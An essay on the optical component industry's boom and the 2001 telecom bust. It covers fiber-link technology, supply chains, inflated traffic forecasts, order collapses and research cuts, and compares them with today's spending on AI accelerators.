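# Optical component innovation after the 2001 telecom bust, and what it suggests about AI hardware

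## Optical components and the boom that ended in 2001

Optical components make, change, amplify, route or detect light in a communication network. The main ones are lasers, modulators, amplifiers and light detectors. Telecom companies bought them in fast-growing numbers in the late 1990s to carry internet traffic, then cut orders sharply once it was clear they had built far more network than they could use. This collapse in telecom investment and equipment orders, known as the telecom bust, began in late 2000 and deepened in 2001 and 2002. It bankrupted some of the largest network operators and wiped out most of their suppliers' stock-market value.

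Writers on AI hardware use the episode as a comparison because technology companies are again spending heavily on equipment ahead of demand that may not arrive. The strength of the comparison depends largely on what the components did and who was paying for them.

### One bit through a fiber link

Suppose a single bit, a 1, travels from San Francisco to New York over a 1990s link that carries 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second. A source laser in San Francisco gives off a steady beam of infrared light at a wavelength near 1,550 nanometers, where glass fiber loses the least light. A modulator then encodes data in the beam by letting light through for a 1 and blocking it for a 0. The bit leaves the modulator as a flash that lasts 400 trillionths of a second and is about 8 centimeters long inside the glass.

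On short, cheap links, engineers skip the separate modulator and switch the laser itself on and off. This works badly over long distances, as the optics researcher Rod Alferness explains in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*. Switching makes the laser's wavelength wobble, and because different wavelengths travel through fiber at different speeds, each flash spreads into its neighbors. This spreading, called chromatic dispersion, affects even a flash without this wobble to some degree.

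The fiber also dims the flash. About 1% of the light is left after 100 kilometers of good fiber, so the carrier (the company that runs the network and sells capacity on it) installs an amplifier every 50 to 100 kilometers. The standard amplifier is a length of fiber containing the element erbium. A pump laser, shining at 980 or 1,480 nanometers, gives the erbium atoms energy, and the passing flash triggers them to release it as more light of the same wavelength. The flash comes out 100 to 1,000 times brighter without being converted to an electrical signal. But each amplifier adds a little noise and doesn't sharpen the flash, so noise and dispersion build up along the route. Carriers add modules that cancel much of the dispersion. Where that isn't enough, they need a regenerator, which converts the signal to electrical form and sends out a fresh flash.

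At Chicago an add-drop multiplexer can take some signals off the fiber and put others on while the bit for New York passes through. In New York a photodetector turns the flash into a pulse of current, and the receiver's electronics determine whether it was a 1 or a 0. JDS Uniphase, of San Jose and Ottawa, sold nearly every part on this route. The descriptions of the parts here largely follow its *Form 10-K* (2001), the company's annual report to US regulators.

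### How WDM and amplifiers multiplied capacity

A fiber can carry many such signals at once if each has its own wavelength. In this technique, called wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), one device combines the wavelengths at the sending end and another separates them at the far end. Engineers had proposed WDM well before it made commercial sense. According to Alferness, the obstacle was that every wavelength needed its own regenerator at every repeater site. In each direction on a 600-kilometer route with a site every 100 kilometers, sixteen wavelengths would need 80 regenerators. An erbium amplifier boosts all the wavelengths together, so the same route would need only five amplifiers.

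The technology writer Jeff Hecht recounts in *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry* that David Payne demonstrated the erbium-doped fiber amplifier in 1987. A joint venture of British Telecom and DuPont had a commercial version by 1990, according to Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers* (2015).

At that point a commercial fiber carried about 1 gigabit per second. In late 1995 the carrier AT&T bought four-wavelength systems from the equipment company Lucent. In March 1996 a young firm, Ciena, introduced a system with 16 wavelengths, which could send 40 gigabits per second over a pair of fibers for up to 600 kilometers. Two years later Lucent was promising 40 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each. By 2000, according to *Growth in the "New Economy"*, a manufacturer was preparing to ship a system that carried 560 gigabits per second over 3,600 kilometers of fiber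 without a regenerator. Capacity had grown roughly 500 times in ten years.

Carriers urgently needed more capacity. The market analyst John Ryan (1997) reported in *WDM technology enriches sales, networks, and investments* that Sprint and MCI were already using about 85% of their fibers on average, so their main routes were close to full. Laying new cable was slow and expensive. Faster electronics could raise a fiber's single signal from 2.5 to 10 gigabits per second, only a fourfold gain. In Ciena's *40-Channel DWDM System Delivering 100 Gb/s of Capacity*, Sprint's chief technology officer said the appeal of the 16-channel system was that it provided 16 times the capacity on existing routes with no additional fiber. Sales of WDM equipment passed $350 million in 1996, seven times the 1995 figure.

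WDM was better for component makers than a boom in cable. A 16-channel link needs 16 source lasers and 16 receivers in each direction, and each amplifier along the way contains up to six pump lasers. WDM also created problems that required more parts. Erbium amplifies some wavelengths more than others, so systems needed filters to even out the gain, and closely packed channels needed devices to stop each laser from drifting into the next one's wavelength. Hecht cites estimates that the world market for fiber-optic components, including cable, grew from around $2 billion in 1990 to $7.1 billion in 1995. But a carrier using only a few of the wavelengths available on a fiber could grow a great deal before it needed another cable, a drawback for suppliers that few people dwelt on at the time.

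### Who sold to whom

Money entered the supply chain through carriers such as AT&T, WorldCom, Sprint and Qwest. They bought finished transmission equipment from system makers, which built it from components. Established system makers included Nortel, Lucent, Alcatel, Ciena, Cisco, Fujitsu and Siemens, and newcomers included Corvis and Sycamore. Nortel alone took 42.9% of the world market for optical transport equipment in 2000, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro in Lightwave's *Nortel Networks leads global optical transport market, reports Dell'Oro* (2001).

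System makers in turn bought lasers, filters and amplifiers from component makers such as JDS Uniphase, SDL, E-TEK Dynamics, Agere, Corning, Furukawa, Sumitomo, Avanex and Oplink. A component maker therefore depended on carriers indirectly, through the handful of system makers it sold to. Nortel, Alcatel and Lucent together accounted for 36% of JDS Uniphase's sales in the year to June 2001.

The levels overlapped, because Nortel and Alcatel had component divisions that competed with their outside suppliers. In 2000 Nortel also paid $1.43 billion for CoreTek, which was developing tunable lasers. Some parts had very few sellers. When JDS Uniphase set out to buy SDL, US antitrust officials found that the two firms together would hold more than 80% of the market for 980-nanometer pump laser chips. JDS Uniphase agreed to sell its own pump laser unit in Zurich to settle the matter, according to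 the Department of Justice's *JDS Uniphase Divests Its Fiber-Optic Pump Laser Business* (2001), and Nortel, its largest customer, bought the unit.

### From the first WDM sales to the bankruptcies of 2002

JDS Uniphase later attributed the boom to WDM, growing data traffic, cheap capital and the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That US law opened existing networks to competitors and drew in new carriers, each of which rushed to build its own network. Internet traffic forecasts that proved far too high encouraged everyone involved.

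The company's sales rose from $87 million in the quarter ending June 1999 to $925 million in the quarter ending December 2000. This overstates the growth in demand, because the first figure covers only Uniphase, a laser maker, before its merger with the Canadian company JDS Fitel took effect, and the combined firm kept buying rivals with its own shares. The deal values below are as of announcement and come from Hecht, except E-TEK's, which comes from Euromoney's *Bright light in the gloom*.

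| Company | Announced | Value at announcement | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDS Fitel (merger with Uniphase) | Early 1999 | $6.1 billion | 30 June 1999 |
| Optical Coating Laboratory | November 1999 | $2.8 billion | 4 February 2000 |
| E-TEK Dynamics | 19 January 2000 | $15.5 billion | 30 June 2000 |
| SDL | 10 July 2000 | $41 billion | 13 February 2001 |

Much of the best evidence on the mood of those years comes from Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*, a history of the field's main annual meeting, OFC. In March 2000, lines of engineers, stock analysts and venture capitalists wound around the Baltimore Convention Center, and the NASDAQ index of mostly technology stocks passed 5,000 for the first time on the day of the opening talk. The index began to fall the following Monday, but optical stocks held up longer. JDS Uniphase's market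 value peaked that summer at $181 billion, about 100 times its and E-TEK's combined sales for the year to June.

An early warning came that autumn, when Light Reading's *Optical Market "in 7% Decline"* (2000) reported Dell'Oro figures showing that third-quarter sales of optical network equipment had fallen 7% from the previous quarter, to $5.5 billion. One weak quarter doesn't prove much, and JDS Uniphase's sales kept rising until December. In March 2001 OFC drew 37,806 people, more than double the year before, to see 970 exhibitors. Hecht notes that too many of them offered nearly identical products, and that at some booths it was hard to find any product at all.

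JDS Uniphase's sales then fell 35% from the previous quarter, to $601 million in the three months to June 2001, according to Laser Focus World's *JDS Uniphase announces fourth-quarter results* (2001). *Report Says Lucent Leads Optical Equipment Market* (2001) puts the world market for optical equipment at $3.5 billion in the third quarter, more than a third below its level a year earlier.

JDS Uniphase also wrote off $50.1 billion of assets for its 2001 fiscal year. Nearly all of this was goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired company exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Accounting rules required JDS Uniphase to record each purchase at the share price when it announced the deal, but it had paid in its own shares, which were just as inflated. The SDL deal was announced at $41 billion, but the shares JDS Uniphase paid were worth $13.5 billion when the deal closed. The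 write-off therefore mostly reflects the fall in stock prices, and very little of it was cash that the company had spent and lost. JDS Uniphase still had $1.6 billion in cash and similar holdings in June 2001. The drop in quarterly sales is a better measure of the damage to its business than the write-off, which people often quote.

In January 2002 Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy with $12 billion of debt. At OFC that March, some exhibitors stayed away because they had run out of money, and many of the 32,944 attendees were looking for work. Ryan, who five years earlier had described carriers running out of capacity, now called 1999 to 2001 "the drunken sailor years". WorldCom went bankrupt in July after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time.

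OFC attendance fell to 15,023 in 2003, down 60% from the peak but still well above the 10,206 in 1999. Attendance is a better guide to commercial excitement than to research, since fewer than 11,000 of the 2001 attendees had registered for the technical sessions. Fiber sales outside China fell less steeply, from 80 million kilometers in 2000 to 43 million in 2003, according to Hecht.

### The two questions about AI hardware

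Price-performance, the amount of computing or transmission capacity that a dollar buys, is useful for comparing this history with AI. When Sprint put 16 signals on a fiber that had carried one, the route's price-performance improved as long as the upgraded link cost less than 16 times as much as the old one. Alferness describes a general pattern in optical networks in which each new generation of equipment cost more in total, but its cost grew more slowly than its capacity.

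An overhang is idle capacity or unused knowledge that lets use or progress resume faster than if people had to build it all again. The standard telecom example of idle capacity is unlit fiber, which is installed fiber with no transmission equipment attached. An example of unused knowledge is a result that Alcatel's researchers presented at OFC in 2001. They had sent 3 terabits (trillion bits) per second through 7,380 kilometers of fiber, enough to cross the Atlantic, when nobody needed close to that much capacity. Unused knowledge is probably the less dependable kind of overhang, because somebody still has to turn a laboratory record into a product that carriers can afford, and the people who know how may have left the industry by the time there is demand.

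The first question about AI hardware is whether the price-performance of AI accelerators would stop improving, or improve more slowly, if demand for them fell as demand for optical components did in 2001. An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-center GPU, that companies build or use mainly to train and run AI models.

The other question is whether idle accelerators and data centers would stay useful until demand came back. The two questions could easily have different answers, since a cable can stay useful for decades even if nobody builds a better laser for it.

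## How lower carrier spending cut orders for components

Many of the forecasts behind the boom were based on the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.5 every year. According to Hecht, the AT&T mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reported in early 1998 that the company's own Internet traffic had only doubled during 1997. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and 8-fold at the rate Odlyzko reported.

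### How the traffic forecast went wrong

The claim had been roughly true for two years. Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic on the main US Internet links grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, as millions of people went online and web browsers made pictures common. Growth then dropped back to about 100% a year. Carriers didn't release detailed traffic data, so Coffman and Odlyzko based their estimates on the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another, and on the carriers' occasional statements. MCI reported 250 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and 170 terabytes a week in December 1997, which is close to a doubling each year. The estimate is loose, since Odlyzko used "doubling" for anything between 70% and 150% a year, but even 150% gives only a 16-fold increase over three years.

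Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that simple arithmetic was enough to check the popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown nearly 17 million times from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, reaching a constant 1.5 million bits per second for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that could manage 28,000 bits per second at best, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Yet when the carrier Level 3 discussed its results for the third quarter of 2000 with analysts, its head, James Crowe, cited a doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of US fiber couldn't keep up with demand.

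The claim lasted so long partly because nobody had figures for total traffic. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once it had competitors, Hecht notes, such figures became trade secrets. People also confused capacity with traffic. Odlyzko pointed out in *off-topic* (2010), a post to a mailing list for network operators, that WorldCom's executives were mostly describing the capacity of UUNet, their own Internet business. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic. On the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, traffic grew 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. The Internet also still accounted for only a small part of the bandwidth in use, according to *Growth in the "New Economy"*, so even explosive Internet growth would have taken some time to fill the networks.

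Professional forecasters gave lower figures for traffic growth than the slogan, which implied a 12.5-fold increase each year. The telecom research firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year, or 27-fold over three years. It isn't clear how many carriers ordered equipment based on the slogan's figure. The slogan may have done more to attract investors than to increase equipment orders.

### Why orders fell further than growth

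Jeff Montgomery, chairman of the research firm ElectroniCast, wrote in Lightwave's *Optoelectronics industry begins restructuring* (2003) that the use of communication services kept growing strongly through 2001 and 2002. Orders for components collapsed anyway, because carriers buy most of their equipment to add capacity, and the amount they add depends on how much traffic grows.

Suppose carriers have 100 units of equipment installed and want to grow by 50% a year, so they order 50 new units. If they lower that target to 20%, they order only 20, a 60% drop, even though the network is still growing. If system makers already have 15 units' worth of components in stock, they use those first and buy only 5 more. Component orders therefore fall by 90%, from 50 units' worth to 5.

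Economists call the first step the accelerator effect. The second is part of what supply chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. If system makers had built up the stock during the boom year, they would have ordered 65 units that year, and the fall in orders would be 92%.

Of the two effects, the one from using up stock ends first. The following year, carriers start with 120 units and need 24 more to grow by 20% again. System makers have no stock left, so they have to buy all 24. Orders rise almost fivefold from the bottom but are still less than half of what they were in the boom. The example leaves out the replacement of old equipment, which would soften the fall. It also leaves out carriers that already own far more than they need and so order nothing.

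The real stock was about as large, relative to sales, as the one in the example. RHK analyst John Lively reports in *Component manufacturers must reassess their priorities* that in spring 2001 the firm estimated the industry's excess components at $1.8 billion, about a quarter of the record $6.85 billion of optical components the industry had sold in 2000. RHK expected sales to fall by 30–35%, or $2.1–2.4 billion, in 2001, after more than doubling every year for four years. If system makers had used up all the excess stock that year, it would account for most of the drop.

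By late 2001, companies had written off more than $2.9 billion of components and optical transmission equipment, but Lively still expected some of the excess to depress sales in 2002. Hatcher (2002) reports in *Telecoms downturn continues* that the head of the component maker Alcatel Optronics was more pessimistic, and thought it unlikely that system makers would ever use up their stock.

Lively's account of how the stock built up is probably the best guide to what went wrong between system makers and their suppliers. Carriers' orders were large and irregular, and system makers had trouble predicting them. In late 1999 one large system maker stopped sending its suppliers forecasts. Its chief executive told them to quadruple their capacity within 12 months and hold more stock, or lose the business. Suppliers were also rushing new parts, such as high-power pump lasers, into production before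 they could make them reliably. Yield, the share of manufactured units that work, was low, so parts ran short. System makers then ordered more than they needed, hoping to get enough, and component makers insisted on large purchase commitments, sometimes for more than the customer's known demand. The companies that received these extra orders saw them as growth.

### Carrier spending and debt

Carriers traditionally put about 20% of their revenue into capital spending, meaning long-lived equipment and buildings. In 1999 and 2000 some spent 30–40%, and Level 3 spent 400%, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* (2002). A carrier can spend at Level 3's rate only with money from lenders and investors. If a carrier with $1 billion in revenue is spending $4 billion a year and its lenders stop lending, a return to the 20% norm would cut its spending by 95%, to $200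 million, even if it lost no customers.

New carriers such as Global Crossing, Williams and 360networks had raised money by selling shares and some $200 billion in bonds. Their plans depended on a low cost per bit, and Lively explains that this cost was calculated for fully used equipment. A 40-channel WDM system is cheap per bit if all 40 wavelengths carry paying traffic. If only ten do, each one's share of the cost of the fiber and amplifiers is four times as large. Some carriers finished entire networks before they had customers for them.

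Carriers owed interest on their debt even when revenue fell short, and new equipment was one of the few large expenses they could put off. They could not always do so immediately, because many had signed construction contracts lasting two or three years. This helps explain why US carriers' capital spending kept rising until 2000, even though their revenue peaked in 1998. After 360networks went bankrupt, investors began to worry about carriers in general, and even companies that were in no danger made cuts. In February 2002 BellSouth, one of the large regional phone companies, cut its already reduced budget again.

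According to RHK, capital spending in North America fell from $97 billion in 2000 to $77 billion in 2001, and RHK expected it to fall to $46–51 billion in 2002. The research firm iSuppli later put the total fall from 2000 to the end of 2003 at 60%, or $62 billion, according to Lightwave's *Carriers' capital expenditures seen bottoming out by year's end* (2003).

The slump was milder worldwide. Lightwave's *Service-provider capex budgets improving* reports that carriers worldwide spent about 31% of their service revenue on capital projects in 2000 and 20% in 2003, when this spending totaled $196 billion. Since revenue was roughly flat, capital spending must have fallen by about a third.

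| What fell | From | To | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American carrier capital spending, one year | $97 billion (2000) | $77 billion (2001) | 21% | Lightwave |
| North American carrier capital spending, two years | $97 billion (2000) | $46–51 billion (2002, expected) | 47–53% | Lightwave |
| Worldwide optical component sales | $6.85 billion (2000) | $4.5–4.8 billion (2001, expected) | 30–35% | Lively |
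| JDS Uniphase quarterly sales | $925 million (to December 2000) | $262 million (to March 2002) | 72% | Hatcher, for 2002 |
| Alcatel Optronics quarterly sales | €156 million (early 2001) | €35.1 million (early 2002) | 77.5% | Hatcher |

The rows cover different regions and periods, so they are only a rough test of the example. But as it predicts, the fall was larger for component makers than for carriers. The JDS Uniphase figure understates the fall, because by 2002 the company's sales included those of SDL, which it hadn't yet bought in December 2000.

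Forecasters had not predicted the fall in sales. *Changing Paths* (Fuchs and Kirchain, 2007) compares a mid-2000 forecast of US fiber-optic sales with actual sales through 2003. Fuchs and Kirchain write that component makers had competed to be first to market with the latest invention, but after the bust their survival depended on unit production costs.

### Lending by equipment makers

The carriers owed some of their debt to their own suppliers. A new carrier with no earnings and no credit history could often buy equipment with a loan from the company selling it, which was called vendor financing. According to the finance magazine CFO, Lucent's lending commitments to customers more than doubled in its 1999 fiscal year and reached $7.2 billion by March 2000, about 19% of that year's sales.

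Each loan to a carrier helped Lucent make a sale, and the sale led to orders for lasers and amplifiers. If the carrier failed, Lucent lost the repayment as well as the next order. Winstar owed Lucent $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001, according to Treasury & Risk (2001). Winstar also sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming Lucent had caused the bankruptcy by not delivering $1 billion of promised financing. The equipment wasn't worth much as security. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, another carrier, and that the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets in bankruptcy was $21.4 million.

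System makers then lent carriers less, which reduced demand further. Nortel's lending commitments fell from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in the first three months of 2001. Lucent's later fell from $5.3 billion to $1.3 billion in about a year, according to GlobalCapital's *Vendors Escaping Bludgeoned Leap Paper*.

eWeek also found that companies sometimes counted these deals as current revenue and sometimes as future revenue. A component maker trying to guess next year's orders would have struggled to tell how much of its customers' growth was paid for by the customers themselves.

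Michael Peterson's *Vendor finance* ranks equipment suppliers among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom, but the sums they lent were small compared with the carriers' bonds. Lucent extended $8.1 billion, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. With Nortel, Cisco and Motorola, the total was about $15 billion, including some commitments. Vendor lending probably made the end of the boom bigger and the fall steeper, but carriers had raised enough elsewhere to overbuild without it.

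### Prices, margins and sales after the bust

Component makers were also getting lower prices for what they sold. In early 2002 Corning sold 10–15% more fiber than in the previous quarter but expected no extra revenue because prices were falling. Lively predicted that component prices would also fall in 2002, while volumes stayed flat or fell.

Six years later the industry was growing again but still made little money. *No relief in sight for optical components sector* (Hanna, 2008) puts component makers' typical gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the product, at 20–30%. JDS Uniphase had 38% and Bookham 24%, while system makers had around 60%.

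Too many companies were selling similar parts. The top 11 shared 65% of the market, and the largest, JDS Uniphase, had just 12%. Investors were also pressing carriers to spend less, and carriers passed that pressure on to system makers, who passed it on to their suppliers. Demand was also growing more slowly than it once had. At the 2008 OFC meeting, analyst Andrew Schmitt pointed to Japan, where download traffic had grown 38% a year since 2004. Excluding new subscribers, bandwidth use had risen by only 18% a year.

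Component sales grew steadily from 2003 to 2008 and then dropped in the recession of early 2009, according to figures from the research firm Ovum in Gazettabyte's *Optical components* (2011). Lightwave's *Ovum* (2011) reports that sales recovered quickly, to $5.6 billion in 2010, the most in ten years. In the four quarters to March 2011, they passed $6 billion for the first time since 2001. Ovum forecast sales of $6.9 billion for 2012, according to TelecomLead's *Global optical components market to reach $6.9 billion*.

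Revenue returned to its 2000 level in about 2012, if that forecast was right and Ovum and RHK were counting the same kinds of parts. Adjusted for inflation, the recovery took longer, because US consumer prices had risen by about a third, making $6.85 billion in 2000 worth around $9 billion in 2012 money. But revenue is a poor guide to how much equipment customers were getting, since a dollar bought much more of it by 2012.

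Component makers had also gained new kinds of customers. Telecom spending accounted for about two-thirds of component sales between 2003 and 2008. Ovum attributes the growth after 2008 partly to fiber connections to homes, mainly in China, and partly to data-center equipment, some of which it guessed was for companies like Google and Facebook.

The supply chain still exaggerated changes in demand. In the year to March 2011, carriers' revenue rose 6%, equipment makers' 15% and component makers' 28%. The new customers explain some of the difference, but Ovum found that equipment makers were again ordering more of the slow-to-deliver parts than they needed. Investors worried about a second bubble, but growth of just over 30% was far below the rate of more than 100% in 1999 and 2000, according to GlobeNewswire's *Market for Optical Component and Modules Maintains Momentum for Growth* (2011).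 Sales of components and modules rose another 7% in 2011, according to Lightwave's *LightCounting*, so the extra orders led to a slowdown this time rather than a crash.

### Whether it was a bubble

Most people who have written about these years call them a bubble. *Irrational Exuberance*, in strategy+business, blames a mix of demand myths, bad forecasts and financing traps. Odlyzko wrote, when announcing a paper on the bubble in 2010, that people in the industry understood the 100-day claim in very different ways. He thinks this alone helps undermine the foundations of much of modern economics.

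*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (2003), by Elise Couper, John Hejkal and Alexander Wolman of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, takes a more forgiving view, treating the boom as a reasonable response to deregulation. This view has considerable merit. The 1996 law had opened a huge market, and a company that waited to see how large it would become risked losing it to others. Traffic was doubling every year, much faster than in any other communication service. Global Crossing's business plan correctly assumed that demand would about double each year, so the company didn't need the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days to justify its cables. But it wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits.

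A market-share target that is sensible for one carrier can be impossible for eight to reach together. Hardy (2014), in *The most important story of the last 30 years*, recalls eight carriers whose plans each called for 60% of the market, all focused on the same five routes. If he means this literally, their plans added up to 480% of the market. In 2003, the Richmond Fed's magazine made the similar point that traffic growth of about 100% a year was good but couldn't supply enough business for all the new carriers.

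Deregulation can therefore explain why so many carriers entered the market, even if none of them was foolish. It doesn't explain as well why the head of a large carrier was still saying in late 2000 that Internet traffic doubled every three or four months, two years after Coffman and Odlyzko had first published a much better estimate. Component makers had the least reliable information about demand, because they mostly saw orders from system makers, and some of those orders were for parts that no carrier had asked for.

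## Research budgets, laboratories and engineers after the bust

JDS Uniphase nearly tripled its research spending at the end of the boom, from $113 million in fiscal 2000 to $326 million in fiscal 2001. Part of the increase probably came from buying companies with their own researchers. By fiscal 2005, JDS Uniphase was spending $94 million, less than it had before it acquired E-TEK and SDL.

### Research spending and its share of revenue

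Research spending as a share of revenue is a common measure of a company's commitment to research, but it can be badly misleading in a bust, as the JDS Uniphase figures show. The company's fiscal year ends in June, and the staff numbers are for the end of each year.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research spending | Research share of revenue | Research staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $3,233 million | $326 million | 10.1% | 2,350 | 19,948 |
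| 2002 | $1,098 million | $255 million | 23.2% | 1,240 | 9,222 |
| 2003 | $676 million | $154 million | 22.7% | 674 | 5,489 |
| 2004 | $636 million | $100 million | 15.6% | 647 | 6,041 |
| 2005 | $712 million | $94 million | 13.2% | 532 | 5,022 |

In fiscal 2002, JDS Uniphase cut research spending by 22% and research staff by 47%. Research spending more than doubled as a share of revenue only because revenue fell by 66%.

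Research spending also falls later than headcount. The 2002 figure includes the pay of people who left partway through the year, so much of the saving appears in 2003, when spending fell by another 40%. Headcount is probably the better early sign of cuts. At first, JDS Uniphase cut its research staff slightly less than the rest of its staff, which it reduced by 55% in fiscal 2002. But over the whole four years, research shrank about as much as the company did, with revenue falling 78%, research staff 77% and research spending 71%.

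The cuts continued after sales stopped falling. In fiscal 2005, JDS Uniphase's revenue rose 12%, but its research staff fell by another 18%. The company held $1.3 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough after subtracting its long-term debts to pay for eight more years of research at the 2005 rate. But it lost $261 million that year, and falling prices kept canceling out many of its savings. It was also diverting resources from new products to deal with late deliveries and low yields, which its factory moves had made worse. The $94 million research budget therefore overstates how much new design work was going on.

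These totals cover more than telecom. JDS Uniphase also made color-shifting pigments for banknotes, lasers for medical instruments and optics for projection televisions. Such products brought in 41% of its revenue in fiscal 2005. If it divided its research money in the same proportions, about $55 million went to communications.

Company totals are an even worse guide to optical research at the system makers. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, had revenue of $8.47 billion in fiscal 2003. Wireless equipment and services made up $5.8 billion of that, according to its *10-K*, and the rest included telephone switches and data equipment as well as optics.

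Nortel spent about $1.9 billion on research in 2005, or 18% of revenue, according to Computerwoche's *Nortel creates metro Ethernet unit, cuts six products*. Microwave Journal puts its 1995 research budget at $1.58 billion, or nearly 15% of revenue. Nortel's reported revenue of $10.5 billion for 2005 was roughly the same as ten years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. Its research budget was also close to its 1995 level after adjusting for inflation, since $1.58 billion in 1995 was worth about $2 billion in 2005 money.

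Nortel's research spending had more or less stopped falling by early 2005. The company spent $474 million on research in the first quarter of that year, compared with $471 million in the same quarter of 2004, according to its *10-Q* (2005), a quarterly report. All these figures need some caution because Nortel had to restate several years of accounts.

### What companies cut and what they kept

JDS Uniphase had bought several companies that worked on similar parts, so it started by dropping overlapping development programs and concentrating the important ones at fewer sites. The fall in research staff therefore somewhat overstates the loss of new ideas, because two teams designing much the same amplifier don't learn twice as much as one.

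JDS Uniphase also gave up some technologies. In August 2002 it agreed to sell most of the assets of its plant in Raleigh, North Carolina. The plant made micro-electro-mechanical systems, which are chips with tiny moving parts, such as mirrors that can steer light from one fiber to another.

One product JDS Uniphase kept was the wavelength blocker, which it had introduced in fiscal 2002. With a blocker in Chicago, for example, a carrier can remotely change which wavelengths pass through the site within milliseconds. Without one, it has to install regenerators or send someone to adjust the equipment by hand. JDS Uniphase sold the blocker mainly as a way for carriers to save money. Three years later, after several rounds of cuts, the company's research priorities included add-drop multiplexers that carriers could reconfigure remotely, tunable lasers, and parts for fiber connections to homes.

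Lucent similarly directed its near-term optical investment toward metro equipment, which serves a single urban area and was still in demand. It gave lower priority to long-haul equipment, which connects distant cities, because carriers had overbuilt those routes for three years.

The products that survived at both companies were ones a carrier could justify buying without a big increase in long-distance traffic. This was a sensible response to a glut, but it meant that research not only shrank but also shifted away from long-distance capacity, which had improved so fast in the 1990s. Progress measured in bits per fiber would slow, even if engineers were making good progress on cost and flexibility.

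### Nortel's laboratories in Ottawa

In 2001 Nortel employed 16,000 people in Ottawa, including 12,000 in research and development, according to Microwave Journal. Its main campus there had 11 buildings with over 2 million square feet. Nortel cut its total workforce from 90,000 to 35,000 by early 2003. Research Money's *Nortel emerging with a leaner global R&D network to meet challenges ahead* later reported about 5,000 research staff in Ottawa and about 2,000 each in China and India. If both Ottawa counts cover the same kinds of jobs, Nortel's research staff in the city had fallen by 58%.

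As at JDS Uniphase, the cuts continued after the worst was over. Nortel reported a quarterly profit in April 2003, its first in three years, but in August and September 2004 it announced that it would cut about 3,250 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It expected about 1,400 of them, or 43%, to be in research and development, mainly in its wireline and optical businesses, so it was not protecting research staff by then. It later canceled six more products or programs, which had cost $73 million a year in research, but refused to name them.

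The work also shifted toward software, which came to account for 80% of Nortel's research spending. Headcounts don't capture this shift, because a company that replaces a hundred laser designers with a hundred programmers still employs the same number of researchers.

Microwave Journal concludes that constant cuts left Nortel's research tradition "in tatters." That seems too sweeping for optics, where a Nortel team was developing digital coherent transmission, which uses a chip to correct the distortion light picks up in a fiber. But the article also describes an engineer who designed microwave radios and then wireless base stations at Nortel, and later joined its 10-gigabit optical equipment group before Nortel laid him off. Someone with that background could probably go back to wireless work and keep using his skills, so optical teams could easily lose experienced designers to other fields.

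### Whether other businesses protected optical research

A company that earns money elsewhere can afford to keep its optical researchers through a slump, but it can also leave the optics business, which a company that makes nothing else cannot do. In 2002 JDS Uniphase noted that some competitors were already planning to sell or close their fiber-optic businesses.

Between fiscal 2002 and 2005, JDS Uniphase's communications revenue fell from about $770 million to $420 million, while its other revenue slipped only from about $320 million to $290 million. (The comparison is rough because the company moved its test instruments from one group to the other.) The non-telecom products also often earned higher margins. Managers therefore had good reason to look for new investments in pigments, coatings and industrial lasers, and the company told investors that it was doing so.

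Nortel's 2004 cuts fit the same pattern, since they largely spared wireless researchers. Non-optical businesses seem to have done more to help these companies survive than to sustain their optical research. But a few companies are too small a sample to establish a general rule. Without its pigment business, JDS Uniphase might have spent a larger share of its research budget on telecom, or it might have run short of cash and spent much less.

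### Venture funding for optical start-ups

Most start-ups had no profits and no business outside optics, so their research lasted only as long as investors paid for it. *Financing photonics* (2003), by the venture investor Vivek Tandon, cites an estimate that $23.4 billion went into the US communications sector in 2000. Optical start-ups received only part of this. By January 2003 venture investment had almost stopped, and Tandon advised investors to assume that the market would not recover before 2006.

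In April 2001, John McQuillan told the audience at a conference he ran on networking start-ups that "downturns favor startups," because established companies were cutting research to protect their earnings. Lightwave reports that 11 of the 41 promising start-ups he had picked in 1999 had since gone public, and larger companies had bought another 22.

McQuillan was right that the established companies would cut research, but start-ups couldn't take advantage of it, and his own figures suggest why. Four-fifths of his 1999 group had gone public or been acquired. These are the two usual ways for venture investors to recover their money, and both were much easier when stock prices were high. Buyers such as Nortel and JDS Uniphase had paid for many of their acquisitions with their own shares. By October 2002 a Nortel share was worth 69 cents, and investors in good optical start-ups had few ways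 to make a profit.

Start-ups still seeking money changed their plans, as the large companies had. According to Tandon, fashionable titles such as "40 Gbit/s and beyond" gave way to ones like "Cash flow positive." He thought the best remaining opportunities were in cheaper manufacturing and in combining several parts on one chip. For example, an amplifier could use a few centimeters of erbium-doped glass on a chip instead of meters of erbium-doped fiber, and a factory could make many such chips on one wafer.

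Tandon also expected no revenue from this kind of work for at least three years. A large company could support the work with sales of its other products during that time, but a start-up had to survive on the cash it already had. Tandon was arguing for investment in optics, so his account of how little money was available is more convincing than his optimism about where it should go.

### What happened to optical inventors

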